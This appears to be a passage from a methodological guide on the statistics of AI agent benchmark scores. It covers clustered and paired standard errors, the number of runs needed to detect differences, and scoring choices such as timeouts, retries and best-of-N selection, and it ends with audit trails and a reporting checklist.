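Related tasks cause a similar problem. Several tasks may come from the same template or code repository, so an agent that fails one is likely to fail the others. Miller's solution is a clustered standard error. For each group of related tasks, the evaluator adds up the differences between the task scores *s*ᵢ and the average score *s̄*, then squares the total:

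SE = (1/*n*) √( Σ over groups (Σ in group (*s*ᵢ − *s̄*))² )

In an extreme case, 500 tasks form 100 groups of five, and the agent passes either all or none of each group. This leaves only 100 independent results, so the margin grows from 3.5 to 7.8 points. Miller found that clustering tripled the standard error on one reading test.

None of these margins includes grader errors, and more attempts don't remove them.

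### Comparing two agents task by task

Suppose agent A passes 400 of 500 tasks and agent B passes 385, a difference of 3 points. Treating the two scores as unrelated gives

SE = √(SE_A² + SE_B²) = 2.6 points,

so the difference is 3 ± 5.1 points, and B could easily be the better agent. But both agents attempted the same tasks, and the individual results contain more information:

| | B passes | B fails |
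|---|---|---|
| A passes | 370 | 30 |
| A fails | 15 | 85 |

The agents differ on only 45 tasks. A paired comparison calculates the difference *d*ᵢ between the two scores on each task (1, 0 or −1 here) and uses the standard deviation of those differences:

SE = SD(*d*) / √*n* = 1.3 points.

The difference is now 3 ± 2.6 points, which is good evidence that A is better on tasks like these. Miller calls this a free gain in precision, and it occurs whenever the same tasks tend to be hard for both agents. With several attempts per task, the evaluator subtracts one agent's average on each task from the other's. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) instead compares the number of successes on each task with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which can detect an improvement from one success to two even if the agent is still not fully reliable. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model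 Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the paired method to more than two models.

The evaluator should also work out in advance how many runs it will take to detect a difference that matters. If the score varies between complete runs with standard deviation σ, detecting a true difference *d* with 80% probability takes about

15.7 × (σ / *d*)²

runs of each agent, at the usual 5% significance level. The median standard deviation in Bjarnason and colleagues' experiments was 1.5 points, so detecting a 2-point improvement takes nine runs and a 1-point improvement takes 36. These numbers apply only to the benchmark's own tasks. They can't establish that the agent would also be better on new ones.

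### Choices that change the score but not the agent

The agent with 360 reliable and 80 unstable tasks averages 400 passes out of 500. Suppose that 30 of its 100 failures are timeouts. The evaluator can then arrive at several different scores:

| Choice | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Count timeouts as failures | 400/500 | 80.0% |
| Drop runs that time out | 400/470 | 85.1% |
| Give every failed task a second attempt | 420/500 | 84.0% |
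| Publish the best of five equally good configurations | 80 + 1.16 × 0.9 | 81.0% |
| Remove 40 tasks after an audit, 30 of which the agent failed | 390/460 | 84.8% |

Dropping timeouts removes the tasks on which the agent was too slow, and that slowness is the agent's fault unless the harness caused the delay. The DeepSWE results that Epoch AI publishes follow a sensible rule that counts timeouts and overlong conversations as failures and excludes errors by the model provider.

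If an agent gets a second attempt after each failure, the score is pass@2 and shouldn't be reported as pass@1. Retries are legitimate if the product itself detects failures and tries again, but then they should be part of the agent being tested, and its reported cost should include them.

The best score among several configurations is partly due to luck. In the table, the standard deviation between runs is 0.9 points, and the best of five such runs is on average 1.16 standard deviations, or about 1.0 points, above the mean. Reiter (2025) describes how large companies submitted many variants of their models to the Arena leaderboard and published only the best result, which he considers meaningless. An evaluator can avoid the problem by choosing the configuration on separate tasks, or by running the winner again and reporting only the new score. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*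 (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026) also advises recording every change to the protocol, the reason for it and its effect on the results.

Dropping broken tasks from a benchmark usually raises an agent's score. Terminal-Bench 4.0 also removed tasks that had become too easy, which lowers the score of any agent that used to solve them. If the old results are still in use, the evaluator should publish scores on both the old and new task sets.

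### Audit trails and a reporting list

Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, proposes the norm "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The trail should describe how people reviewed the benchmark and what they removed, which unstated details the tests require, what the maintainers did to prevent leaks, and how much uncertainty remains. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, the evaluator should publish a second score for that part.

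Ganhotra's main example is SWE-bench Verified. Companies used its scores to choose coding tools for 18 months before OpenAI withdrew its support, and a manager who saw "70%" in a sales presentation couldn't know how many tasks were faulty. OpenAI later audited SWE-bench Pro too but didn't publish the list of broken tasks, so nobody else could calculate a corrected score. He wants the same standard for companies' private benchmarks. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.5 included a 73.1% score on an internal coding test, but no information about the test's tasks or how they were checked.

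The main difficulty with publishing a full audit trail is that it can expose the hidden tests, and developers might then train on them, deliberately or not. An evaluator can reduce this risk by publishing the verdict on each task but giving the tests only to an outside auditor. Audits also contain mistakes, as the disagreement between OpenAI's two reviews of SWE-bench Pro shows, so the trail should include how reviewers reached their verdicts. Even an imperfect trail lets readers recalculate the score without the disputed tasks.

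A complete report on the example agent might contain the following:

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Benchmark version | Version 2.1, all 500 tasks |
| Agent | Exact model version, scaffold, temperature and reasoning setting |
| Harness | Version, container images, network access, and measures against leaks |
| Limits | 60 minutes and 8 GB of memory per attempt |
| Attempts | Five per task; timeouts count as failures; 12 attempts rerun after provider outages |
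| Selection | Four prompts tried on 50 separate tasks before the final runs |
| Score | 80.0%, ±0.8 points on these tasks and ±3.1 on similar ones |
| Reliability | pass^5 of 72.5% |
| Cost | $2.00 per attempt, or $2.50 per success |
| Known grader errors | Reviewers rejected 2 of 50 sampled passes and accepted 6 of 50 sampled failures |
| Audited subset | 83.7% on the 430 tasks that passed review |
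| Data | Result of every attempt at every task, with logs where privacy allows |
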